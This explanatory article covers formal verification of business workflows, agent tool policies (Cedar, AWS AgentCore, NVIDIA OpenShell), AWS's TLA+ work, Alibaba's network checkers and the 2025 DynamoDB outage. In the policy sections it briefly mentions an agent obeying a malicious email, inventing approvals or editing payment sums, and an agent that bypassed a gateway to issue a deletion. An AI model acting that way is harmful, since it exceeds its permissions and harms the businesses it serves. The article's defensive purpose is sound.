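Many companies now draw their workflows in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a standard for such diagrams. A parallel gateway in BPMN either starts all branches or waits for all of them. An exclusive gateway either chooses one branch or lets each arriving branch continue. The shop's double payment results from a parallel gateway followed by an exclusive one, and its deadlock results from the opposite order.

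Kräuter and colleagues built a checker that works inside a BPMN drawing program. It highlights the faulty part of the diagram and, for most kinds of error, animates a counterexample by moving tokens along the arrows. It also offers one-click repairs. They tried it on eight realistic models and found violations in two. Checking each model took no more than 10 milliseconds.

The checker can suggest two repairs for a double execution like the shop's. One changes the exclusive gateway to a parallel one, so that the workflow waits for both branches. The other changes the parallel gateway to an exclusive one, so that the workflow starts only one branch. Either repair makes the refund workflow sound, but with the second, the shop pays some refunds without a fraud check and others without asking the manager. A developer who only wanted to clear the warning might not notice this.

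Prinz and Choi argue in *BPMNinvest* that state-exploring checkers have a different weakness, because one fault can hide another. If a workflow gets stuck early, the search never reaches a double execution further on, and the developer learns of it only after repairing the deadlock. The browser also crashed when they used the checker by Kräuter and colleagues to analyse a small diagram with an endless supply of tokens.

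Their own 2025 tool examines the diagram's structure instead of its states. In the worst case its running time grows with the cube of the diagram's size, but they report that the analyses took less than 2 milliseconds in 95% of the cases they considered. The tool also covers inclusive gateways, which can start any combination of branches and, when joining them, wait for whichever ones are active. These gateways are hard to translate into Petri nets. Favre (2014), in *Detecting, Understanding, and Fixing Control-Flow Errors in Business Process Models*, proved that the models behind many earlier techniques cannot represent such joins satisfactorily. In the SAP diagrams, a naive translation of one workflow with 22 possible endings would have needed about 4 million transitions for the final join alone.

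### What soundness leaves out

A workflow net replaces decisions about data with free choices, so a workflow can get stuck even if its net is sound. Suppose the shop sends refunds below €100 down one branch and refunds above €100 down another. The net shows only a choice between two branches and is sound, but a refund of exactly €100 fits neither branch and gets stuck. Leaving out data can also cause false alarms. If two later choices both depend on the amount, the net includes runs in which they contradict each other, and the checker may report a deadlock that no real refund could cause. *On the Marriage of Theory and Practice in Data-Aware Business Processes* (2025) addresses both problems by adding data to BPMN diagrams and translating them for a model checker that supports data.

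The net doesn't include people or time either. Van der Aalst explicitly leaves out who carries out each step, so a workflow can be sound even if the same employee can request a refund and approve it. Soundness also doesn't depend on whether the refund takes a day or three years.

Soundness doesn't rule out every double payment. If a complaint sends a request back to *ready* after the shop has paid the customer, the shop may pay again, but the net can still be sound because each request can eventually leave the loop. A sound workflow can also have the wrong steps. For example, a workflow whose only step is "pay whatever the customer asks" meets all three conditions.

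## How are rules about order, data and permissions checked?

A sound workflow can still pay every customer whatever they ask, so the shop also has to state its own rules and check them. A rule such as "no payment before approval" concerns the order of steps, and a program can check it by searching the workflow diagram while tracking whether approval has happened. The amount can be wrong even when the steps are in the right order, so the shop also needs conditions on the data before and after each step. Permissions are usually written in separate access policies, which an SMT solver can compare.

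### Writing down a rule about order

The usual notation for such rules is linear temporal logic. Its original version describes programs that run forever, whereas a refund request ends after a few steps. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022), in *Declarative Process Specifications*, therefore use a version for finite runs, in which exactly one event happens at each moment. Four of its operators are enough here:

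- "Always p" (□p) means that p holds from now until the end of the run.
- "Eventually p" (◇p) means that p holds now or at some later moment before the run ends.
- "p until q" (p U q) means that q does happen, and p holds at every moment before it.
- "p weak until q" (p W q) means the same, except that q need never happen if p holds to the end.

With ¬ for "not", the shop's rule becomes

(¬pay) W approve

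The shop needs the weak version because some requests are never approved. If the manager refuses and nobody pays, the outcome is acceptable, but the formula with the ordinary "until" would count that run as a violation. Other processes need the ordinary version. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (2025) uses it for a rule that no manual check may happen until an automatic one has, so a run with no automatic check breaks the rule.

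A formula can easily look right but put the events in the wrong order. "Always, if the shop pays, then eventually the manager approves" requires the approval to come after the payment. "Deploy approval", an example policy from Xavier and colleagues, has the same form. As written, it requires an approval to follow each use of the deployment tool. Unless "deploy" there means only a request to deploy, the software could go live before anyone approved it and the check would still pass.

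Finite runs also change the meaning of some formulas. On an infinite run, "always eventually p" means that p keeps happening. De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that on a finite run it means only that p holds at the last moment, so a developer who copies the formula from a textbook about infinite runs will get a different rule. However, finite runs make it easier to check that every request gets an answer, because a request closed without one has definitely broken the rule.

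These formulas can describe what happens in a run but not what could have happened instead. De Giacomo and Vardi note that they can state that an action's precondition holds whenever the action occurs, but not that the action is possible whenever its precondition holds. So they can't replace the soundness check, which tests whether a case *can* always finish.

### Searching for a path that skips approval

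An algorithm can translate any such formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a run one event at a time and accepts it only if it satisfies the formula. The shop's rule needs three states:

| Current state | After "approve" | After "pay" | After any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | approved | violated | waiting |
| approved | approved | approved | approved |
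| violated | violated | violated | violated |

The automaton starts in *waiting* and accepts any run that doesn't end in *violated*. Di Ciccio and Montali draw the same automaton for a university where nobody may enrol before uploading their certificates.

In a simplified refund workflow, the fraud check comes first. It sends suspicious requests to "refuse" and clean ones to "ask manager", which leads to either "approve" or "refuse". "Approve" leads to "pay", and both "pay" and "refuse" lead to the end. A developer has added the shortcut for refunds under €20, an arrow straight from the fraud check to "pay". Counting the start and the end, the graph has seven nodes.

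Xavier and colleagues check such a graph by searching through pairs of a node and an automaton state, beginning at (start, waiting). Whenever the search follows an arrow to a new node, the automaton reads that node's event. The fraud check is neither a payment nor an approval, so the next pair is (fraud check, waiting). From there the arrows lead to (ask manager, waiting), (refuse, waiting) and (pay, violated). The last pair breaks the rule, and the program can trace the path back to print the counterexample: start, fraud check, pay.

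If the search continued, it would reach ten pairs, including both (pay, violated) and (pay, approved). The program has to record pairs rather than nodes because, if it first reached "pay" through the manager and marked that node safe, it would never examine the shortcut. Once the developer removes the shortcut, the search reaches eight pairs, none of them violated, so the rule holds for every path through the graph.

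The search visits at most as many pairs as the number of graph nodes times the number of automaton states, here 7 × 3 = 21. Loops can't make it run forever, because the program doesn't revisit a pair. For a fixed rule, the work grows only in proportion to the size of the graph. In a benchmark of 18 small agent workflows, Xavier and colleagues never needed more than 24 pairs.

Complicated rules take more computation to check. De Giacomo and Vardi note that the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the formula, though not with the size of the system. In the tool by Xavier and colleagues, a rule that something must follow within k steps needs k + 2 states, and joining two rules with "and" multiplies their numbers of states. Ten three-state rules joined this way could need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. The shop can avoid this by checking the ten rules one after another, because a workflow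 satisfies all of them exactly when it satisfies each.

The answer also depends on whether the workflow can actually follow the paths in the graph. The search treats every conditional arrow as possible, so it can raise the same false alarms as a soundness check that leaves out data, and Xavier and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. Parallel branches also cause false alarms, because they define a path as following one arrow at a time. In the original workflow, where the fraud check and the manager's decision run side by side, a path through the fraud-check branch reaches "pay" without passing the approval. The search would report this as a violation, but it can't happen because the join waits for both branches. Searching the markings of the workflow net instead avoids this false alarm, since each marking records the progress of both branches, though there can be far more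 markings than nodes.

### When sensible rules conflict

The formula "no payment before approval" allows any number of payments after one approval, so the run "approve, pay, pay" satisfies it. Di Ciccio and Montali list a stricter rule, alternate precedence, which requires a new approval between one payment and the next. Its automaton also has three states, but a payment moves it from *approved* back to *waiting*, so a second payment without a new approval violates the rule. This would catch the case where a complaint sends a request round the loop and it gets paid twice, which a soundness check misses.

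Adding more rules has its own danger. Suppose the shop adopts these three:

- No payment may happen before the manager approves.
- After every payment, the agent must email the customer a confirmation.
- Once the manager has approved, the agent may send no more emails about the request.

Someone may have added the last rule to stop the agent from arguing with customers. Each rule makes sense alone, but together they make payment impossible, because a payment needs an approval before it and an email after it. Di Ciccio and Montali call such an activity dead. To check whether an activity is dead, a program combines the automata for all the rules with an automaton that requires the activity to occur at least once. If the combined automaton accepts no run, the activity is dead. This check is worth running first, because a workflow that can never make a payment trivially satisfies "no payment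 before approval".

Rules of this kind can also specify a workflow without a diagram. A diagram permits only the runs drawn in it, whereas a set of rules permits every run that doesn't break one of them. This suits an agent that chooses its own steps, but the rules also permit any dangerous step that nobody thought to forbid. The two kinds of specification are closely related, and *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) translates sound workflow nets into temporal rules.

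### The edited amount

A customer asks for €80 and the manager approves. Before the payment goes out, someone, perhaps the agent after misreading a second email, changes the amount to €800, and the shop pays it. The events "approve, edit, pay" are in the right order, so the automaton finishes in *approved*, even though the manager only agreed to €80.

The shop could try to fix this by adding another rule about order, that every edit cancels the approval. The automaton would then return to *waiting* after the edit, and the payment would be a violation. This works as long as the model contains every event that can change the amount, but it doesn't catch an agent that skips the edit and sends €800 to the payment service. The shop could also replace "approve" and "pay" with separate events for each sum, such as "approve 80" and "pay 80", but the automaton would then need a state for every possible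 amount.

It is better to talk about the amounts directly, using preconditions and postconditions like those in Meijer's design. Let *amount* be the sum on the request and *approved* the sum to which the manager agreed:

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| approve | nothing paid yet | *approved* = *amount* |
| edit | nothing paid yet | *amount* = the new sum |
| pay | nothing paid yet, and *approved* = *amount* | the customer has received *amount* |

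Each step must also leave everything else unchanged, which is the frame condition from Meijer's file-deletion example. Without this condition, an approval might also alter the amount, so nobody could conclude anything from the table.

A checker carries these facts from step to step. Say the request is for *a* euros, where *a* can be any sum. After "approve", the checker records that *amount* = *a* and *approved* = *a*. If "pay" comes next, its precondition holds for every possible *a*. But if "edit" comes next and changes the sum to *b*, then *amount* = *b* while *approved* is still *a*. To allow the payment, the checker would have to prove that *a* = *b*. It uses an SMT solver to look for values with *a* ≠ *b*, and the solver finds some, such as *a* = 80 and *b* = 800.

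The developer can now change the edit step so that it also erases the approval. The check will still fail if an arrow leads from "edit" to "pay", because *approved* will be empty at payment. Once the developer redirects that arrow to the manager, no edited amount can be paid until the manager approves it, and the proof succeeds for all amounts.

Where several paths meet, the checker may assume only what is true on all of them. Loops are harder because someone has to find a statement that stays true on every round, and a program can't always do this by itself. If the shop pays in instalments, the statement could be "the total paid never exceeds the approved sum". Lamport's buffer proof follows the same pattern.

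De Giacomo and Vardi show that preconditions, effects and the rule that everything else stays the same can also be written as temporal formulas, using an older notation for planning problems. The facts in these formulas can only be true or false, so the shop would again need a separate fact for every sum of money, whereas an SMT solver can handle the numbers directly.

The language model writes the sum into the payment request only during the run, so the payment service has to compare it with the approved sum and reject the request if they differ. The comparison and the payment must be a single step, or an edit could be made between them. The formal model can then allow the agent to request any sum, and the proof still holds because the service never pays a wrong sum.

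The approved sum must also come from a source the agent can't alter. Oracle describes a design in which software converts each proposed action into structured facts and checks them against formal rules, and it acknowledges that the result depends on the accuracy of those facts. One of its example rules prohibits deleting production machines unless an approved change request is attached. Read literally, this rule has the same gap as the shop's first formula, because a request approved for one machine might be attached to the deletion of another. Oracle does list "approval binding" among the controls a broader system might include, and comparing *approved* with *amount* is a simple example.

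### Comparing two access policies

An access policy determines whether each request to use a tool is allowed. The result may depend on who is asking, which tool they want to use and what inputs they supply. Policies change often, and the usual question is whether the new version allows any request that the old one denied. An SMT solver can search for such a request.

Suppose the agent may pay refunds below €500, except on orders more than 90 days old. A manager finds the exception too strict for small sums, and a developer rewrites it to cover only orders that are more than 90 days old *and* refunds above €200. In the input language of most SMT solvers, the comparison looks like this:

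```
(declare-const amount Int)
(declare-const age Int)
(assert (and (> amount 0) (>= age 0)))

(define-fun old-allows () Bool
  (and (< amount 500)
       (not (> age 90))))

(define-fun new-allows () Bool
  (and (< amount 500)
       (not (and (> age 90) (> amount 200)))))

(assert (and new-allows (not old-allows)))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The first three lines declare the amount and age as whole numbers and exclude impossible values. The two definitions state the policies, and the last assertion limits the search to requests on which they disagree. The solver returns "sat", meaning that such a request exists, and gives an example, perhaps a €150 refund on a 120-day-old order. The developer can then ask the manager whether that was intended.

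The reverse search, for a request that only the old policy allows, returns "unsat" because no such request exists. The new policy is therefore strictly more permissive, since it allows everything the old one does and at least one more request. If both searches returned "unsat", the policies would be equivalent, even if they were written differently.

In an example adapted from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a discount policy excludes limited-edition products, and an edit adds a second condition to the exclusion. The extra condition narrows the exclusion, although it looks stricter, so an order for 73 limited-edition items that used to be blocked now goes through. I suspect most reviewers would miss this in a long policy file.

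The same kind of query can check whether one employee can both request a refund and approve it, which the workflow net left open. The solver searches for a person whom the policy allows to request and approve the same refund. If it finds one, the shop can add the condition that the approver must differ from the requester and run the query again.

Comparing a new policy with an old one doesn't reveal errors they share. If the old policy mistakenly let the agent refund €5,000, a new version with the same mistake will count as equivalent.

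### Policy checkers at AWS and NVIDIA

AWS was analysing access policies this way before it sold tools for AI agents. Its engine Zelkova translates policies into questions for SMT solvers and underlies IAM Access Analyzer, a service that customers use to check who can reach their data. For agents, AWS uses Cedar, an open-source policy language it developed. Cedar has no loops and keeps no memory between requests, which makes its policies much easier to translate into formulas than ordinary program code. It allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

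The Cedar analysis tool compares policies and looks for several kinds of mistake. In AWS's examples, one refund policy requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", so it can never allow anything. A discount policy applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, so it allows everything. In a third example, one policy permits gold customers' refunds below $100 and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, so together they block every gold customer's refund. The tool can detect this conflict but can't identify which policy is wrong, although someone may well have typed "less than" instead of "greater than".

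In March 2026, AWS released Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which applies Cedar to agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks every request against the policies, so a language model that follows instructions in a malicious email still can't make a forbidden call through the gateway. The gateway also hides tools that the policies would never let the agent use. According to AWS, developers can write the rules in plain English, and the product translates them into Cedar policies and checks those policies by automated reasoning.

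AWS claims that this checking significantly improves the generated policies, but its article gives no figure. The checks it describes would reveal a policy that allows everything, denies everything or refers to a tool that doesn't exist. If the language model wrote a limit of €5,000 where the shop meant €500, the checks would miss the error because the policy would still be consistent. The gateway can refuse only requests that pass through it, so it would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which sent its deletion command directly.

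AWS also sells a service that checks a language model's statements against rules. In *Prove It, Part 2*, Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues (2026) give the example of a chatbot that tells a customer that $30,000 down on a $350,000 house qualifies for a conventional loan. Language models translate the statement into values, and an SMT solver calculates that the down payment is 8.57%, below the 20% that the bank's rule requires, so the statement is invalid. *Prove It, Part 2* reports that over 99% of the cases the system marked as valid on a test set were marked correctly. This is AWS's own measurement, and it doesn't show how many correct answers the system failed to mark as valid. The check only reports problems, so the application must decide whether to block the answer.

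NVIDIA's OpenShell is at an earlier stage, and NVIDIA describes it as still "being built". It is an open-source runtime that places each agent in its own sandbox and enforces policies from outside. A supervisor inspects outgoing requests and, according to NVIDIA, can let an agent read through an interface but not write through it. OpenShell's Policy Prover uses formal logic to check whether an agent's permissions, including any access that outside services contribute, stay within boundaries set by the operator. This is the same search as before, with the operator's boundary in place of the old policy. NVIDIA refers to "modeled permissions", so the result doesn't cover permissions missing from the model. It is safer to regard the prover as a prototype until there is evidence of how it performs in use. Oracle's design is a proposal rather than a product.

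### Expressiveness, scale and skill

The three methods differ in what they can express and in how much work they take:

| Rules about | Can express | Becomes expensive with | Skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order (automaton and graph) | What must come before, after or never | Parallel branches, complicated formulas | Choosing the right formula, often from a list of templates |
| Data (preconditions and postconditions) | Relations between values at different steps | Loops, difficult arithmetic | Describing what every step changes, finding statements that survive loops |
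| Permissions (SMT comparison) | Who may use which tool, with which inputs | Many interacting policies, complicated conditions | Writing policies, knowing what to compare them with |

Order rules take the least work to start with if the agent's software already contains a workflow graph that a tool can extract. Conditions on data can express the most but take the most work, because someone has to describe each tool accurately and keep the description up to date. The shop should probably write them only for the steps that move money. Comparing policies takes little extra work once they are written in a language like Cedar, so there is no good reason to skip it when they change. AWS says that deciding a single Cedar request takes time proportional to the size of the input in common cases, but we can't infer from this how long a comparison takes, because a comparison covers all possible requests.

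Some rules need more than one method. A Cedar policy evaluates each request separately and keeps no record of whether the manager has approved. To enforce "no payment before approval", another part of the system has to record the approval and supply it to the policy as data. In AWS's discount example, the customer's tier comes from a signed login token that the language model can't alter, while the order size comes from the model's own tool call. If the approved sum also came from the tool call, an agent could invent an approval for €800 and the policy would accept it. The shop should therefore have the payment service look up the approval in its own records.

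## What has verification achieved in cloud and network operations?

Amazon and Alibaba have used formal methods for years to check large automated operations. Their software copies data between data centres, replaces failed machines and redirects traffic, mostly without a person approving each step. Nearly all the published evidence comes from engineers who built or used the checks. It is good on individual faults but weaker on how much more reliable the services became.

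### Amazon's TLA+ models

Engineers at AWS began using TLA+ in 2011. Lamport created this language for specifying systems in which many things happen at once, and it comes with a model checker called TLC. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, list what it found in four systems:

| System | Part specified | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
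| S3 | Moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | No bug found, one missed |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and proof that an optimization was safe |

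One of the DynamoDB bugs could lose customers' data. The engineer who designed the replication had already tested it with lost, duplicated and reordered messages, and had found several early mistakes by writing informal proofs. He then learned TLA+, wrote the specification in a couple of weeks and ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines. TLC found that data could be lost if failures and recoveries happened in a particular order while other work was going on. The shortest sequence of events that triggered the bug had 35 steps, so a person would be unlikely to think of testing it. Design reviews and code reviews had also missed the bug.

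The engineer is convinced that more conventional work would not have found it, though nobody ran that comparison. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the 2015 journal version of the article, provides better evidence. It describes an S3 bug that several reviews had missed and that surfaced only after months of testing. Another engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. When he added the fix the team had already designed and reviewed, TLC showed that the problem could still occur through a different sequence of steps, but a stronger fix passed.

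In another case, two engineers independently wrote quite different specifications of the same algorithm and found the same critical bug, so the results don't seem to depend much on who writes the model. They do depend on which properties the engineers check. TLC missed the bug in the lock manager because it broke a liveness property, and the engineers hadn't set TLC to check liveness.

The models remained useful after the first check. When the DynamoDB engineer later designed a way to move data between data centres, he added it to the existing specification and found a bug in the new design before anyone built it. By 2014 seven teams were using TLA+, and AWS (2023) reported finding more than 100 TLA+ models in a search of its code.

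### What AWS does now

The early reports said that engineers at every level could get useful results from TLA+ in two to three weeks. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that as the method spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn it, apparently because TLA+ looks more like mathematics than like a programming language. The two accounts could both be true if the first users were unusually motivated, and some of them did learn TLA+ on evenings and weekends.

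AWS now also uses P, a language in which a developer describes a system as several state machines that send each other messages. This is close to how AWS programmers already think about their services. The S3 team used P when it changed the service so that anyone who reads a file immediately after a write sees the new version. According to Brooker and Desai, modeling the change in P eliminated several design bugs early.

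They also describe an unexpected financial benefit. A model of how the Aurora database commits transactions showed that a commit could take 1.5 network round trips instead of two without breaking any safety property. Engineers who work on such systems are cautious, and a check lets them try optimizations they would otherwise avoid.

AWS reserves full proofs for a few critical boundaries, such as its access-policy language and the barrier between a customer's virtual machine and the computer it runs on. Elsewhere it relies heavily on lighter methods, such as running the real code in a simulator that controls the timing of every message, or deliberately causing faults to see whether the system recovers. Amazon's shopping site ran 733 of these fault-injection experiments before its 2024 Prime Day sale. AWS evidently still considers testing necessary after a model has been checked.

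### Checking a network change before it is applied

A router sends each packet on to a neighbour according to a table. It builds this table from its own configuration and from the routes that other routers announce, so an edit to one router can redirect traffic in another country. Engineers can't see this by reading the edited lines. Software checks the change in four steps:

1. It collects the present configuration of every router, the connections between them and the routes announced from outside.
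2. It applies the proposed commands to a copy of this information.
3. It simulates the routers' announcements until the tables settle, and computes the path that each kind of traffic would take. The result is called a forwarding model.
4. It tests the forwarding model against properties such as "nothing blocks traffic to the name servers", or compares it with the model of the present network.

Batfish's *Introduction to Forwarding Change Validation* explains how to use both kinds of test in step 4 before deploying a change.

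Alibaba has used its tool for this, Hoyan, on its global network since 2018. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) explains why the company could not adopt an existing checker. One candidate translated the whole network into a single formula for an SMT solver and did not finish within 24 hours on less than a tenth of the network. Ordinary simulation was fast but had to be rerun for every combination of broken links. Hoyan simulates the network once and attaches a small formula to each route, stating which links must work for the route to arrive. It discards any case that needs more failures than the engineers want to consider.

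The formulas also cover route announcements that arrive in different orders. In a simplified example from Alibaba's network, engineers wanted two routers, A and B, to send certain traffic through neighbour C instead of neighbour D. They added a rule that raised the priority of C's route when A passed it on to B. But if D's announcement reaches A first, A prefers it and drops C's route, so the new rule never applies and the traffic still goes through D. A single simulation might cover only the order in which the rule works.

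Hoyan's main problem was an inaccurate model of the routers. Manufacturers interpret the same command differently. For example, one command removes all private network numbers from a route on one manufacturer's routers, but on another's it removes only those before the first number that isn't private. Before Hoyan accounted for such differences, fewer than 60% of its results were correct on 79% of the network's address ranges. It now compares its predictions with the routes that monitoring systems collect. Ye and colleagues report accuracy close to 100% after they found a number of these differences and corrected the model.

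They also report that the rate of network incidents triggered by updates fell by more than half in 2019, Hoyan's second year. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that misconfiguration used to cause 56% of Alibaba's network incidents and now causes 5%. These shares don't directly show the number of incidents, but if all other incidents had stayed constant, misconfiguration incidents would have fallen by about 96%. The network has grown several times larger, so other incidents may well have increased, but even if they had quadrupled, the fall would still exceed 80%. Alibaba may also have improved its procedures in other ways over the same years, and Yuan and colleagues say only that Hoyan "helps reduce" the share. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that checking operations in advance prevents accidents, because it concerns real incidents over several years.

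Hoyan at first checked mainly whether traffic could reach its destination. Once it was catching reachability errors, overloaded links became one of the major causes of incidents during network changes, and from 2020 Alibaba extended the tool to predict how much traffic each link would carry.

### Comparing the network before and after

A rule such as "traffic can reach its destination" doesn't detect traffic that arrives by the wrong path. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Network Verification*, describe a change at Alibaba that was meant to keep certain traffic from region A to region D out of region B, and to leave all other traffic alone. It took engineers four attempts over three weeks:

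- In the first attempt the traffic did not move, because an old setting on region B's routers overrode the change.
- In the second it moved, but a typing error diverted unrelated traffic as well.
- The third corrected the typing error, and only then did the engineers notice that the traffic they had moved was bouncing back through region B. An old mistake in the link costs was responsible. The fault had already been there in the second attempt, but they had missed it among 46 groups of changed paths.
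- The fourth worked.

Alibaba's existing verification tool did not catch these errors. To catch them, engineers would have had to specify the correct path for each of about a million classes of traffic. The researchers' tool, Rela, lets engineers state only what should change and requires everything else to stay the same. It represents the old and new paths as automata, applies the intended change to the old paths, and checks whether the result equals the new ones. This resembles the comparison of two access policies in the previous section, except that Rela checks for a particular intended difference rather than for any difference.

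When Xu and colleagues ran Rela on the same change, it reported both faults in the second attempt at once, so the third was unnecessary. It also reported 17 unexpected differences on the first attempt, which turned out to be harmless side effects or simulation errors. Someone had to examine these and add an exception to the specification. A careless exception could hide a real fault, but the engineers would have had to examine the same 17 differences by hand even without Rela.

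The researchers also collected every complicated, high-risk change that a committee at Alibaba reviewed between June 2023 and January 2024. Rela's language could fully express the intended effect on traffic for 97% of them, and 93% needed fewer than ten basic requirements. Half needed only the requirement that no traffic change its path. Rela checked 80% of the changes within 20 minutes, though the longest took 150 minutes. Simulating the network before and after took another 140 minutes. Yuan and colleagues have since made Hoyan's simulation about five times faster by spreading it over many servers.

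These figures show that engineers can write the specifications and that the check runs fast enough, but they don't measure how many faults Rela would have caught. Rela checks only the paths of traffic seen during the previous hour, so it could miss a change's effect on a weekly backup. Walker (2024), one of Rela's designers, reports that a large cloud provider now uses Rela to validate all complex changes.

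### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

DynamoDB was Amazon's first big success with TLA+, but that work covered how the database replicates data. On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB failed in AWS's Northern Virginia region because of the automation that maintains its internet address (AWS, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, 2025).

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan, which lists the machines that should handle requests for each of DynamoDB's names. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that the work continues if one copy fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the plan in use. After it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it applied.

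The following table shows the sequence that caused the outage. The plan numbers are invented.

| Step | What happens | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enactor A takes plan 100 and confirms that it is newer than plan 99 | 99 |
| 2 | Delays hold A up while the Planner produces plans 101 to 120 | 99 |
| 3 | Enactor B takes plan 120, confirms that it is newer, and applies it | 120 |
| 4 | B starts deleting plans much older than 120 | 120 |
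| 5 | A, relying on its check from step 1, applies plan 100 | 100 |
| 6 | B's clean-up deletes plan 100 | none |

DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address. The missing plan also prevented the Enactors from applying any later plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand.

The invariant "the plan in use has not been deleted" fails at step 6. A stricter rule, "no name ever goes back to an older plan", fails at step 5. The underlying mistake is the same as checking a refund against the approved sum and then paying it in a separate step.

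A very small model can reproduce the fault. Suppose plan 0 is in use, A wants to apply plan 1 and B wants to apply plan 2. A has two steps, check and apply. B has three steps, check, apply and delete every plan older than plan 2. These five steps can interleave in ten orders. Two of them reproduce the outage because A checks before B applies plan 2, then applies plan 1 before B deletes the older plans. In another two, A applies plan 1 after B has deleted it, which also breaks the invariant if A has kept a copy.

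The model can also be used to test repairs. One repair is to stop the clean-up from deleting the plan in use. This prevents the two orders that match the outage, but A can still apply plan 1 after its deletion. A better repair is to repeat the comparison in the same transaction as the write, so that A can never replace a newer plan with an older one. All ten orders are then safe. AWS disabled the automation worldwide and promised to fix the race before turning it back on, but did not describe the repair.

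Finding a fault this way is much easier after the event than before it. The small model treats checking and applying as separate steps because we already know that the gap between them matters. AWS says that an Enactor usually finishes quickly, so an engineer modelling the system in September might well have treated the two as a single step, and the model would have passed. The engineer might also have left out the clean-up as housekeeping. AWS doesn't say whether anyone had modelled this automation. If a model had included both details, however, the rarity of the combination would not have mattered, because a model checker tries rare orders of events as well as common ones.

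The outage continued after the DNS records were restored at 2:25 a.m. The software that manages AWS's physical servers must regularly renew its hold on each one, and it could not do so while DynamoDB was down. By then, so many renewals were due at once that they timed out and went back into the queue. The software made no progress until engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted machines, and it had recovered by 5:28 a.m. Other effects lasted until the afternoon.

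TLA+ is poorly suited to predicting this kind of failure. Whether the renewals finish in time depends on the number of servers and the speed of each renewal, which a model of permitted steps normally omits. In 2014 Newcombe and colleagues knew of no feasible way to model how retries and delays can cripple a large system. AWS now uses simulation for this, but Brooker and Desai say the available tools are at an early stage and the modelling is complex and expensive.

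### What it costs

Verifying a single design has taken modest effort and computing power in the documented cases. At AWS, an engineer could learn TLA+ and specify a difficult algorithm in a few weeks, and ten rented machines were enough for the hardest check. That investment is small compared with the harm of losing customers' data, but it would be harder to justify for a procedure whose worst outcome is a delayed report.

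Keeping a model accurate takes work for as long as the system runs. Alibaba compares Hoyan's predictions with the real network every day, and experts investigate the differences. They have found nine types of problem and 16 further differences between manufacturers. The 2025 paper on Hoyan, published eight years after the project began, has 25 authors, which gives a rough idea of the effort. A smaller company could use an existing tool such as Batfish, but it would still need somebody who can tell whether an unexpected result comes from a fault in the network or in the model.

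AI tools might reduce the effort of writing formal models. In 2025, Brooker and Desai predicted that language models would soon help developers create them, much as they already help write tests, but they didn't measure how much effort this would save. A language model could draft the two Enactors in a few seconds. It is harder to decide whether applying a plan counts as one step or two, and TLC can't detect a mistake in that choice.

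## What has it achieved in medicine, spaceflight and plant operation?

People carry out most of the steps in a hospital, and they can improvise when a procedure fails. A nurse who has waited too long for blood can phone the blood bank, whereas the automation could not restore DynamoDB's address when it disappeared. Improvisation can also keep a faulty procedure in use, because patients usually get what they need anyway. An AI agent that took over some of the steps might not improvise as sensibly, so the faults that staff have learned to work around would matter more.

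### A checklist for blood transfusions

Computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts worked with clinicians at Baystate Medical Center to describe hospital processes precisely enough for a model checker. *Analyzing Medical Processes* (Chen, Avrunin and colleagues, 2008) describes how they checked a blood transfusion process, starting from a 40-item checklist in a standard nursing reference that they considered unusually detailed. Most hospital documents are less precise. *Designing Property Specifications to Improve the Safety of the Blood Transfusion Process* (Henneman, Cobleigh and colleagues) warns that even in highly regulated work such as transfusion, guidelines may be vague and staff may misunderstand them.

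The team wrote the nurse's procedure in Little-JIL, a language originally designed to describe software development, and connected it to a simpler model of the blood bank. A Little-JIL process is a tree of steps that can be divided into smaller steps. A symbol shows whether the smaller steps happen in order, in parallel or as alternatives. If a step fails, an exception handler takes over, and whoever writes the process must state whether it then continues, restarts the step or ends. Parallel steps can exchange messages, so the nurse can order blood and ask whether it is ready.

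A translator turned this tree into input for two model checkers, SPIN and FLAVERS. It reduced the number of states by simplifying the process in ways that could cause false alarms but never hide a violation. Chen and colleagues say false alarms were rare.

The team collected more than 60 properties of a safe transfusion. One, a liveness property, was that a nurse who orders blood eventually picks it up. The checker returned a counterexample in which the laboratory had no current record of the patient's blood type. The checklist was written for the usual case, in which this record already exists. Without it, the blood bank waits for a sample that nobody has told the nurse to take, and the nurse waits for the blood. *Experience Modeling and Analyzing Medical Processes* (Avrunin, Clarke and colleagues, 2010) reports that this deadlock also happened on real wards, where the nurse would eventually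 notice the delay and call the blood bank to sort it out. Staff had some idea that this could happen but did not know how to change the procedure to prevent it.

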